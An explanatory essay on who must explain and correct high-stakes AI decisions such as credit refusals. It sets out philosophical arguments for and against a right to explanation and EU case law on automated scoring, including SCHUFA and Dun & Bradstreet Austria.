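# Explaining and Correcting High-Stakes AI Decisions After Deployment

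## Who owes information about a high-stakes AI decision, and to whom?

Banks, employers, public agencies and hospitals use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a benefit or a treatment. The system infers an output from the data it receives, typically a prediction, score or recommendation, and the organisation then acts on it. A decision is high-stakes when it has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, as a refusal of credit or medical care does. Since the 1970s, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have given people some right to information about such decisions. That right matters from a system's first real use, through every update, until its withdrawal.

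The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies an AI system, and the operator is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. The user is the person who works with the output, such as a loan officer, a caseworker or a doctor, and the decision-subject is the person the decision is about. Regulators check whether the others follow the law.

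Other sources use these terms differently. The EU AI Act calls the operator a "deployer" and uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, importers, distributors and deployers (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which sorts the people around a model by role, uses "operator" for whoever gives the system inputs and receives its outputs. It also gives a separate role to data-subjects, the people whose records trained the model. For a credit model, these are mostly earlier applicants, who may not know their records were used.

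### A refused loan

An invented lender scores its applicants with a short formula:

score = 300 + 4 × monthly income in hundreds of euros − 40 × missed payments − 2 × debt as a percentage of income

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 350. One applicant earns €3,000 a month, has one missed payment on record and has debts equal to 30% of income. The score is 300 + 120 − 40 − 60 = 320, so the lender refuses the loan. But the missed payment belongs to someone else. Without it, the applicant would score 360 and get the loan. Anyone can check this score by hand, but real credit models are often much harder to read.

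The provider knows why the formula has these weights and how well it did on test data, but knows nothing about this applicant. The operator set the cutoff at 350 and holds the applicant's file. If it bought the model, it may know little about how the provider built it beyond the instructions for use, which explain the system's purpose and proper use. The loan officer sees a score of 320 on a screen. The applicant knows nothing about the formula, but is the only person who knows without checking any records that they never missed a payment. A regulator may know none of this until somebody complains. In two of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios, web advertising and route planning, the authorities usually start examining a system only after a complaint or a request for information.

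These groups also need different information. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that an operator might want to know whether a system can inform its employees' decisions and reduce costs, while the people affected might want to know whether it discriminates against their group. Users need to know when to distrust an output. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes users as buffers between a system's recommendations and more vulnerable people, and argues that they need to understand their own legal liability. It also argues that decision-subjects often need information about their legal rights as well as about the system. Needs vary even within the same role, depending on a person's knowledge of AI and of the field in question, according to *Information That Matters* (2024). In that study, people without AI expertise asked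 the questions and the researchers answered them aloud.

Some of these interests conflict. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that an organisation may prefer that nobody finds its error, since discovery can damage trust in it or expose it to liability. They also point out that developers and operators have to show that a model is reliable in general, but the burden of detecting an error in a particular decision falls on the decision-subject. A loan applicant has to do this without having seen the file or the formula. This burden is the main reason the operator owes information to the decision-subject, and the provider owes information to the operator, who otherwise could not explain much.

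### From input data to the final act

A lender's record of an applicant's income, debt and payment history may be wrong. A model turns that record into a score, a threshold turns the score into an approval or a denial, and a person or a program sends the applicant a letter with the decision.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, put this chain into symbols. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, which nobody can observe in advance. Let $x$ be the applicant's true features and $p(x)$ the true probability of repayment given those features. The lender has neither. It has recorded features $\tilde{x}$ and a model's estimate $\hat{p}$, and it lends if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ fixes how much risk of misjudging people it accepts. The decision can then go wrong in two senses:

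- It is normatively incorrect if it differs from $y$, for instance because the lender turned away someone who would have repaid.
- It is epistemically incorrect if it differs from the decision that $p(x)$ and the same threshold would give, for instance because the lender turned away someone whose true features cleared its own bar.

Both tests measure the lender against its own aims, so they don't address objections that those aims are wrong or that the threshold is too harsh.

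In the loan case, $\tilde{x}$ contains one missed payment and $x$ contains none. The formula gives the true features a score of 360, so a lender that stands by its formula has no reason left to refuse. The score does not prove that the applicant would repay, or even that the formula weighs such features correctly.

People can be involved at several points in a lending decision. A clerk may type in the income, and a manager chooses the 350. A loan officer may have the power to depart from the score, or may only pass on the result. Tomsett and colleagues treat the senior employees who set the business rule as the real decision-makers in lending, because the staff who meet the customer only communicate its result. A refusal may also go to human review, meaning reconsideration by a person with the information, competence and authority to change the outcome.

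A human name on the letter is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision. In *Minding the machine*, a study of the first EU rule on automated decisions, Bygrave (2000) argues that a decision still rests solely on automated processing if nobody actively assesses the result before it becomes official. When a person does exercise real discretion, explaining the model is no longer enough to explain the decision, because a loan officer can misuse a sound score or make up for a bad one. Huang and Grote set this problem aside as deserving a separate paper. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* addressed it by basing its explanations on a flow chart of the whole process, including the person who oversees the algorithm.

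### Seven things an applicant might get

People often use "explanation" for several different things. The loan case separates them.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Telling a person that an AI system plays a part in a decision about them | "We use an automated scoring system to assess applications." |
| System-level explanation | An account of how the system works in general | "Income raises the score, missed payments and debt lower it, and we approve at 350." |
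| Individual explanation | An account of why one decision came out as it did | "You scored 320: income added 120 points, a missed payment took off 40 and debt took off 60." |
| Justification | Reasons why using the system, or deciding in this way, is acceptable | The lender publishes evidence that the score predicts repayment equally well for men and women. |
| Recourse | What a person can change to get a better decision in future | "With debt at 15% of income, or an income of €3,750, you would reach 350." |
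| Contestation | Challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for its reversal | The applicant replies that the missed payment is another person's and asks for the loan. |
| Rectification | Correcting the data, the decision or the system, and repairing the harm done | The lender removes the payment, rescores the applicant at 360 and grants the loan. |

Huang and Grote distinguish justification, recourse and contestation. Justification concerns the model as a whole and everyone it might be used on. Laypeople cannot reasonably check it themselves, so experts have to produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to assurance that the evidence exists and is good enough. Recourse and contestation both concern a decision about one person. Recourse assumes the decision was sound and is aimed at the next one, while contestation is an attempt to undo a decision that may not have been sound.

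Confusing recourse with contestation can harm applicants. Every number in the recourse row is correct, but an applicant who followed the advice would halve their debt to make up for somebody else's missed payment, and the wrong record would still be there.

Researchers who start from the questions people ask reach similar categories. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists "how" questions about the model's general logic, "why" questions about a given prediction and "how to be that" questions about getting a different prediction. These correspond to system-level explanation, individual explanation and recourse. An applicant with a false record has another question, whether the information in the record is true.

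According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), people who enter inputs and read outputs mostly ask what a system is doing, while decision-subjects ask why. The paper reads the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as letting people learn which personal information a system holds and which factors contributed to an outcome, but not how that information got in or how the system calculates with it. This division seems a little too neat for the loan case. "A missed payment" is a fair answer when the applicant asks why, but the error occurred as the information went into the file, and the applicant may have to ask about that to get it corrected.

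### Why duties continue after release

Even if a provider tested the lender's formula exhaustively before release, this applicant would still lose the loan, because the formula worked as designed but later received a faulty input.

Before release, a developer measures a model's average performance on data kept back from training. Huang and Grote explain that the result reliably predicts future performance if the test set is large enough and the people the model is later used on resemble the people in it. Once the system is in use, new errors enter the files, the mix of applicants changes, and conditions can drift away from those reflected in the training data. The AI Act's definitions allow for this. The Act defines testing data as a means of confirming expected performance before a system reaches the market, and it has separate terms for the monitoring that providers do afterwards and for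 a "substantial modification" of a system already in use.

Updates also complicate explanation. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in May and in June raises the penalty for a missed payment from 40 points to 60. The same file now scores 300. An explanation computed with the new version would not give the reasons for the May refusal, so the operator must record which version and inputs produced the original 320. Updates can also make recourse advice out of date. An applicant who spends a year cutting debt to 15% of income will still be refused if the lender has meanwhile raised the approval threshold to 370.

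During development, the people who want explanations are mostly those building the model, who use them to find bugs and improve accuracy. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how deployment adds managers, customers, auditors, regulators and the people the decisions affect. Before release, a 5% error rate is a property of a test set, but once the system is in use, each error is a refusal given to a particular person, whom the operator can identify, inform and compensate.

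### From refusal letters to the AI Act

The duty to give reasons for a refusal is older than modern machine learning. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status, according to the Federal Register (1999). The U.S. Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, religion, age and other grounds. They also required creditors to tell applicants their decision within 30 days of a completed application, and entitled anyone refused to a statement of the "specific reasons". The amendments also allowed lenders to use statistical scoring that considered age, called an "empirically derived credit system", if it was statistically sound and did not count old age against an applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 has its own notice requirement, which extends to insurance and employment, according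 to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*.

The early letters could be poor. In October 1980 the car-finance company GMAC told an applicant named Fischl only that "credit references are insufficient". It also marked the section on outside information as inapplicable, although it had obtained a credit report. Fischl learned more specific reasons by telephoning, according to the court record on Justia, a legal database.

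Another GMAC refusal resembles the invented loan case. In April 1979 the company told a woman named Sayers that her history included delinquent debts and a "foreclosure, repossession, suit or bankruptcy". No such event had happened. A supervisor had misread a credit bureau's code for an account passed to a collection agency. Sayers checked her file at the bureau and reported the error to GMAC, where an employee admitted the mistake but would neither correct the notice nor reconsider the loan. In *Sayers v. General Motors Acceptance Corp* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri awarded her $500 in actual and $500 in punitive damages. The court quoted the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, according to which a statement of reasons gives the applicant "a chance to rectify the mistake". Yet it also found that GMAC would have refused the loan anyway, because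 the delinquent debts were real. Sayers was owed a true reason even though it would not have changed the outcome, whereas the invented applicant is owed the loan as well as a true record.

European law came to the subject through data protection. Bygrave traces its rule on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which few other countries copied at first. In 1990 the European Commission, proposing a rule for the whole Community, worried that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" alone. It later added the concern that officials would give too much weight to machine results because they look objective. The Data Protection Directive, which the European Union adopted in 1995, gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and named creditworthiness as an example. It also entitled them to see their data, to know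 the "logic involved", to have inaccurate data corrected, and to have third parties who had received the data told of the correction. Trade secrecy was a concern from the start, and the Council's draft of February 1995, *Directive 95/ /EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, protected business confidentiality but did not allow a person to be refused all information.

The GDPR, which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the rule in *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* and added explicit rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The AI Act of 2024 then imposed duties on providers and deployers. Its right to explanation (European Commission, *Article 86*) covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so a decision can be covered even if a human makes it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*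 amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and postponed the dates for high-risk systems (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

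## Why should people be given an explanation at all?

The US Congress wanted lenders to explain refusals so that applicants could correct mistakes. That is a good reason, but it only partly applies to Sayers, whom GMAC would have refused even with a correct record. It also doesn't settle whether a lender with another way to catch mistakes would still have to explain its refusals. Philosophers and lawyers have offered further grounds for a duty to explain, but critics doubt that these establish a right to an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that showing that explanations do good is easier than showing that people have a right to them, because establishing a right also requires justifying the burden on whoever has to provide them.

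### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and the city used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it was unable to explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from this case and argues as follows:

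1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy": having a say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected.
2. Opaque institutions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement.
5. A constraint on decision-makers that meets these conditions is a right, so people have a right to explanation.

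People have a strong interest in an explanation only when others have authority over them and they cannot realistically opt out. Private institutions have this kind of authority if they control goods that people need to carry out their plans, as banks often do.

Vredenburgh's right to explanation requires an institution to state its rule and the main reasons for it, and to tell people what generally causes the outcome it is looking for. A lender, for example, would say that it counts missed payments because they predict default, and would describe what tends to help people repay. This is a system-level explanation with a justification. It also discourages gaming, because an applicant who follows the advice actually becomes more likely to repay.

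This would be too little for the invented loan applicant. Even if the lender published its formula and defended every weight, the applicant would still not know that the file contained another person's missed payment. Vredenburgh does allow for more personal explanations where correcting a mistake matters more, such as in a society where poorer people need loans to get an education. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) likewise objects that system-wide transparency helps people protest against a system but not against a single wrong decision.

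Cordasco and colleagues doubt that the interest in self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. An explanation useful for self-advocacy has to be true, and outsiders have to be able to check it. They argue that these requirements worsen open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker discovers the criteria along the way. Choosing the head of a new research team might be an example. They would base a duty to explain on legality, fairness or trust, where those apply. The objection seems weaker for credit and benefits decisions, where the organisation can usually state its criteria in advance.

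### Planning, consideration and public power

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue, in Huang and Grote's summary, that to plan their lives, people need society to work in a way that is regular, understandable and open to correction. Someone who learns how to turn a refusal into an approval can reach a goal by planning instead of by luck. They can then pursue other goals that depend on it, such as starting a delivery business once a loan has paid for the van.

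Some refusals depend on things that nobody can change, such as when a health insurer rejects a request because of a pre-existing condition. Taylor argues that an explanation still helps in this case, because the person can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system. That seems right, but the planning argument then supports stable rules as much as explanations, since updates can make advice out of date.

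Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people consideration in how they reach decisions about them. Part of this duty concerns evidence: a decision-maker can wrong someone by ignoring evidence it has, or by using evidence that it would be immoral to use. The rest concerns how the decision-maker acts on the evidence. An organisation that cannot tell what drives its model will struggle to know whether it has met these duties, and this counts against an opaque system even if the applicant never asks for reasons. Testing can show whether a model ignores relevant evidence when it assesses applicants in general, but it gives less assurance that the organisation properly considered one unusual applicant.

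Lawyers have an older argument from due process, which requires a public body to give people notice and a hearing before interfering with their basic rights. People can hardly answer a case against them if they do not know what it is. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, add that written reasons leave a record for later review and help both sides judge the chances of an appeal. Meyerson and Mackenzie (2018), whom Buijsman quotes, hold that defendants should have an opportunity to be heard even if the right result does not require it. Their view would explain why Sayers had a grievance.

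Binns (2018) and Lazar (2024) are concerned with power. According to Binns, institutions must be able to justify their rules and decisions by principles that citizens share, rather than by controversial claims that some might reasonably reject, a requirement philosophers call public reason. Lazar argues that AI systems intensify existing power relations, so the people who authorise that power must be able to check that institutions use it legitimately. Good results would not be enough, because citizens who cannot examine the systems that govern them lose some of their self-government.

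These arguments support telling the public what a system is for and how it works, but they less clearly support telling one applicant why they scored 320. Buijsman describes transparency frameworks that aim at legitimacy by publishing a model's goals, its performance and biases, and how well human oversight works, without revealing the model's inner workings.

### Are people any easier to understand?

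Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that opaque algorithms are a special threat. A loan officer can always give reasons, but people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, so the reasons may have little to do with what produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than an unshaven one. A law that required operators to reveal a model's inner workings would therefore hold machines to a standard that people do not meet.

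Zerilli and colleagues nevertheless support some right to explanation. They want machines held to roughly the same standard as officials, who usually name the one or two factors that mattered most in a decision and briefly say why.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI can be as transparent as people are, but denies that this is enough. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from one person to the next. The processes in AI systems vary with their data and goals, and they change quickly, so a system may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect than a prejudiced clerk's. Hill also appeals to the fear that AI might destroy humanity, but that has little bearing on decisions like credit scoring. The point about discrimination is relevant, but it seems to me mainly an argument for testing, because a new kind of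 bias spread over thousands of refusals would be very hard to see in one applicant's letter.

Vredenburgh's argument largely avoids the double-standard objection because it applies to human institutions too. One of its main examples is the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, which never tells the accused man the charge against him. The argument also doesn't require anyone to report a decision-maker's private motives. A bank would owe its customers an explanation of its lending rule and the reasons for it, whether it relied on loan officers or a model.

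### Is an accurate system enough?

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) disputes that explanations are necessary. Doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked, and London sees no reason to ask more of AI. When doctors do not understand the underlying causes, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed or put patients through needless tests. Krishnan (2020) similarly argues that an auditor can find discriminatory bias by comparing outcomes across groups, without any explanation of the model.

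Buijsman replies that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides how to use its output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for those who also saw the output of a system with 86% accuracy. The second group did no better because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Explanations might help people decide when to defer to a system, but Buijsman concedes that the common kinds have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He also accepts that if an opaque system does produce better decisions in practice, an argument based on outcomes gives no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain.

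Accuracy and explainability may also conflict less than London suggests. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between them. An operator who says that only an opaque model is accurate enough should therefore have compared it with a simpler one.

Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes for a different reason. People want explanations that let them assess fairness and protect their autonomy. Such explanations often have to give reasons, which Taylor thinks are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, Taylor compares the request to asking a cloud why it rained. But the lender chose the model and the threshold, and it can give its reasons for both choices even if the model has none. It may still be unable to give the reason for a particular score.

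In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they argue that such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The invented loan case partly supports their view. An audit of average accuracy would probably miss the applicant's false record, but a right to see the file would reveal it without any explanation of the model. Individual explanations matter more when the data are correct but the reasoning is wrong. It is hard to know how rare those cases are, because the errors that explanations would have caught go uncounted when no explanations are given.

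Vredenburgh considers a related objection, that people need only evidence of wrongdoing. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a number of low-skilled service jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though Behm never got an explanation. But most applicants have no lawyer in the family. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score may not know that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is doubtful. They need to know the employer's reasoning to see what is wrong with it.

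### Can people use what they get?

Even a necessary explanation might be too burdensome to provide or help too little. Vredenburgh presents this as a dilemma in which a detailed explanation is useless to most people, but a simple one may leave out what they need. Tailoring each explanation to its recipient would solve both problems but would place an intolerable burden on the organisation.

According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that people need both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly, and that laypeople cannot be expected to have either. Laypeople can probably understand counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with €750 more income a month", since children learn to reason in this way between about five and twelve. But understanding the explanation does not tell an applicant whether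 the decision was right.

Vredenburgh proposes keeping the explanation simple and giving people free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, claimants got notices that said "failure to cooperate". Vi Simpson, a state senator, recalled that people could once call a caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing. An advocate who sees many such notices can also spot patterns that no single claimant could. Access to this kind of help seems to me the most practical part of the proposal, though it makes the right to an explanation cost more than sending a letter.

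The amount of explanation should also depend on what is at stake. Vredenburgh would require none for trivial decisions. When a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. When an organisation allocates benefits among competing candidates, a more abstract explanation can be enough if everyone is equally well placed to use it. According to Huang and Grote, critics such as Taylor, and Karlan and Kugelberg, object that the right would require far more openness than public policy or even good scientific practice does now. Vredenburgh can reply that the requirement varies with the stakes and the type of decision.

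A simple account of a complex model may still be false. An article from Tech Policy Press, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, warns that such approximations can create misplaced trust, and concludes that the right is feasible only for models that people can interpret directly. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues go further. They list four jobs that giving reasons does in law:

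- It makes decision-makers more careful, because they know they will have to defend the result.
- It helps people answer and appeal decisions.
- It respects both sides as people who act on reasons.
- It strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that machine-generated explanations fail at or are unsuited to the first three. A model does not take more care because someone will read its explanation, and technical methods produce something more like a clue for experts than an explanation for the public. They are worried because these explanations do very well at strengthening authority. People comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with an empty justification, so a fluent explanation could persuade someone to accept a bad decision.

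Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow that explanations might influence the people around a model, but suspect the effect is small. Their argument is strongest against automatic explanations that nobody at the organisation vouches for. It is weaker against a duty on the operator to explain, because the operator's managers can still feel pressure when they have to defend a rule in public.

### An opaque diagnosis and a transparent debt

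London's argument is strongest in cases like a hospital model that finds cancer on scans more accurately than the radiologists do, but nobody can say what in the image leads to a given result. A less accurate tool would miss more cancers. The planning argument hardly applies, because a patient does not want to learn how to change the diagnosis while the tumour stays the same.

A patient has to decide about treatment. Chan (2023), quoted by Buijsman, argues that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation. A doctor can often give that explanation without explaining the model. If the model flags a spot and a biopsy confirms cancer, the doctor can explain the biopsy, the disease and the options. This fits Buijsman's proposal that organisations may use opaque AI for high-stakes work if a person can explain the final decision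 without referring to the model. The patient should still hear how often the model is wrong.

The case changes if the hospital uses a score to ration care, because accuracy does not show that the score measures the right thing. Huang and Grote mention health costs as a poor stand-in for health needs. A model could predict costs perfectly and still pass over sick people on whom the health system has spent little.

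Vredenburgh uses the Australian government's automated system for finding welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, as an example of an unfair rule that anyone can understand. The system estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system could calculate that this person had earned too much while unemployed and issue a debt. The method produced many false debts for people with seasonal or irregular work.

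Public campaigns explained how the system calculated debts, and Vredenburgh reports that people could then correct mistakes without learning how it had handled their own cases. This system-level explanation was enough to expose the error. An individual explanation, "we divided your annual income by 26", would also have been complete and truthful, but the debt would still have been wrong. The flaw becomes clear when someone asks why the government assumed that casual workers earn the same amount every fortnight. Even a person who sees the flaw needs somewhere to appeal, and Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation cannot overturn a decision by itself.

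### What international principles ask of operators

Three international texts adopt parts of these arguments. None is legally binding.

In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which made "explicability" one of four ethical principles, partly because people cannot properly contest a decision without information about it. This is the due process argument, and also the part of the self-advocacy argument that concerns correcting mistakes. Under the guidelines, people should be able to demand a timely explanation, suited to their expertise, when a system significantly affects their lives. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and for those cases it suggested other measures, such as traceable records, audits and clear communication about what the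 system can do. The need for explanation depends on the context and on how serious an error would be, much as in Vredenburgh's test of stakes, so an accurate but opaque diagnostic tool could be acceptable.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Under the revised principles, organisations should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and help them understand its abilities and limits. Organisations should also give plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful", a qualification that reflects the worries about cost and about what laypeople can use. A separate clause, without that qualification, calls for information that enables people to challenge an output that harms them. The 2019 version combined the two, so that people would base a challenge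 on plain information about the factors and logic. In the revised text, the provision on challenges no longer depends on that explanation, which suits cases like the false missed payment.

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It comes closest to the arguments about public power, since it presents transparency as a way to support democracy and let the public scrutinise institutions for corruption and discrimination. It also recommends that people know when AI has informed a decision about them and be able to get the reasons if the decision affects their rights and freedoms. They should then be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. Indiana's welfare claimants lost access to such a person when the state automated its system.

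## What must an operator explain under European Union law?

People in the European Union can go to court for an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given them a right to one since 2018, although its wording was vague enough that scholars doubted the right existed. That right covers decisions a system makes without real human involvement. A newer directive gives borrowers a separate right to an explanation. The AI Act adds another for decisions people make with the help of certain "high-risk" systems, the category that carries the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban.

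### A right that the articles never named

The GDPR puts its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. An operator is normally a controller, and so is a credit bureau that calculates scores for banks. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned, Article 14 when it gets the data from another source, and Article 15 when the person asks what data it holds. Under all three, the controller must disclose "the existence of automated decision-making", give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

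These duties depend on Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

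None of these four articles contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty by itself.

Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that the binding text contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. One of their arguments was that Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time a controller obtains the data, when there is usually no decision to explain, so they can only require a general account of how the system works. Article 15 uses the same words, they argued, so it presumably requires the same thing. Selbst and Powles answered that the information the GDPR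 requires is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, and that somebody contesting a decision needs to know about that decision.

The invented loan applicant would receive only a system-level explanation under the narrow reading. The broad reading would also require an explanation of the individual decision, and only that explanation would reveal the incorrectly recorded missed payment.

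### When the score is the decision

The first major test involved SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. It holds 943 million records on 67.9 million people and 6 million companies, and runs more than 165 million credit checks a year, according to *German court permits telecoms to share customer data with SCHUFA for fraud*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. A bank that receives a SCHUFA score makes its own loan decision. Hubrig (2026) writes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the German cases, that banks referred rejected applicants to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a non-binding probability and that the bank had made the decision.

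On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall only on the bank, which usually lacks the information, and not on the credit bureau that has it. If the invented lender had bought its score of 320 from a bureau and simply applied its cutoff, the bureau would have to give the applicant an explanation.

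Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) reported that the GDPR prohibits businesses from giving SCHUFA's scores "a determining role". This is the general rule, but there are exceptions for contracts, laws and consent.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* explains that the Court left national courts to find out in each case whether a score had determined the bank's decision, rather than presuming that scores generally do. German courts then disagreed with one another. The score's role was also difficult to prove, because a rejected customer could hardly know how much weight the bank had given it.

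### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known in the court papers as CK. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and concluded that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from saying more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the bureau had broken the GDPR. The bureau had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand how it had reached her score.

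That judgment was final, but CK still got nothing from it. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the bureau had done enough, even though it had supplied no further information. CK went to court again. The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the bureau owed her, and the expert's minimum was demanding:

- the personal data that the bureau had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
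- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the formula gave CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data would receive the same value

The expert also wanted the bureau to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether its account was true. There was good reason to check, because the information sent to CK showed a very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

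The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won her first case.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court began with the words "meaningful information", whose meaning differs between the EU's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful" and the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", while the English and German words can mean both easy to understand and of some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them. It then considered the purpose of the right, noting that people cannot properly give their view of a decision or contest it if they do not understand the reasons for it.

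On that basis the Court found that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The ruling largely settled the dispute of 2016 and 2017 in favour of the broad reading, at least for decisions within Article 22. The Court's reasoning also matches the due process argument for explanations.

A controller that uses someone's data to reach a specific result must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the bureau's real profile of CK differed from the one it had described, it therefore had to give her access to the real one and explain why the two differed. A general statement about equal weighting would not be enough.

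The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself, though the Court did not rule out including it in an answer. The Court added that complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining, so a lender that chooses a complicated model must still give a simple and truthful account of what it did.

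The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It said only that a national court might accept such an explanation in a case like CK's, and did not require it or approve it for every system.

The judgment does not specify which variation a lender should choose. The hypothetical lender could mention the missed payment, or only the debt, which would leave the false record undiscovered. An applicant would be much safer with an answer that showed the effect of varying each input in turn.

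The Court noted that people can check whether their data are accurate under a different part of Article 15, which gives them the right to see the data. That right would be enough to expose the false missed payment, but seeing accurate data would not have shown CK why the bureau thought she could not pay €10.

### Who weighs a trade secret

Credit bureaus regularly argue that an explanation would reveal how their scores work. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the GDPR's preamble, access to data should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

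Austria's data protection law went further, excluding access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance.

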